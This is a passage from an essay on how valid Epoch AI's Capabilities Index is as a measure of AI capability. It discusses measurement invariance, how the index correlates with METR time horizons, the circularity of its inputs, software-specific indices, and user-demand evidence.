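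Comparisons between people and AI models can fail even more basically. People without specialist training score very high on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. If one ability raised scores on both tests and each test worked the same way for everyone, people would need more of that ability than these models to explain the ARC-AGI scores and less of it to explain the GPQA scores, so no choice of difficulties and slopes could fit both results. The analyst has to add a second ability or give up invariance.

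Epoch AI notes that ECI's difficulty estimates reflect how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not for people. A score of 150 therefore has no human equivalent, even though Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad underlying capability.

Questionnaires designed for people have the same problem. In the personality study mentioned earlier, the open-mindedness item had such a low loading that the language model's score can't mean what it usually means for a person. A full test of invariance needs many people and many AI models to answer the same items, and the 17 models in the study that rejected factor analysis would be too few.

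Invariance may fail between generations of AI models too. A reasoning model can work through a long calculation step by step where an older model had to answer at once, so calculations may become easier relative to questions of fact. Difficulties estimated from older models would then be wrong for newer ones, including in an adaptive test. Researchers could check this with existing data by estimating difficulties separately for reasoning models and other models and comparing the estimates.

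### Task length, merged code and use

The closest thing to a real-world check on ECI is its relationship with time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures these as how long people take to do the tasks that an AI model completes at a given success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts time horizons, which are easier to interpret because their unit is human working time, with ECI, which lacks such a unit so that it can combine many kinds of benchmark.

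Ho and colleagues fitted a line to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon from ECI's predecessor, using about 60% of the AI models that had both measures. On the remaining 40%, the line explained 85% of the variation. A similar line from GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median across 18 single benchmarks was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks also involve software.

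The combined index therefore predicted better than most of its parts, but the test was small and easy. It used only about 26 models, with about ten left for validation. Ho and colleagues split the models at random, not by date, so the validation models mostly fell between models used to fit the line. As with other correlations between benchmarks, release date may also explain much of the result. A harder test would compare models released in the same few months.

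That test now needs more care, because ECI's 59 inputs include METR's time horizons and several other measures that are closer to real work than an exam is. Cognition's FrontierCode grades code on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. GDPval consists of tasks from many professions, and the Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects. Including these measures probably makes ECI a better summary, but a correlation between ECI and any of them is no longer independent evidence. Epoch AI could restore the independence by leaving out one of these benchmarks, refitting the index and predicting the missing scores.

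Relying on a single score can also lead someone to choose the wrong model for a particular job. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On an index made only from software benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. These gaps are no larger than the uncertainty in many ECI scores, so neither lead is certain. Still, the software index is the better starting point for choosing a model to write code.

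Evidence from users shows which models they choose, but not how well their work turns out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates demand for 93 model versions. A one-standard-deviation increase in ECI raised the logarithm of demand by about 2.05, roughly an eightfold increase in demand. People may prefer models with higher ECI because they work better, or partly because the benchmark results behind ECI also appear in the models' announcements. Chatbot Arena votes also record only people's preferences.

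None of these studies compares an AI model's estimated capability with the share of its code that maintainers merged, or with how much work its users finished. Such a study could use existing statistical methods. Researchers could record each model's ECI before a project began, assign similar tasks to different models, and hide from the maintainers which model wrote each change.
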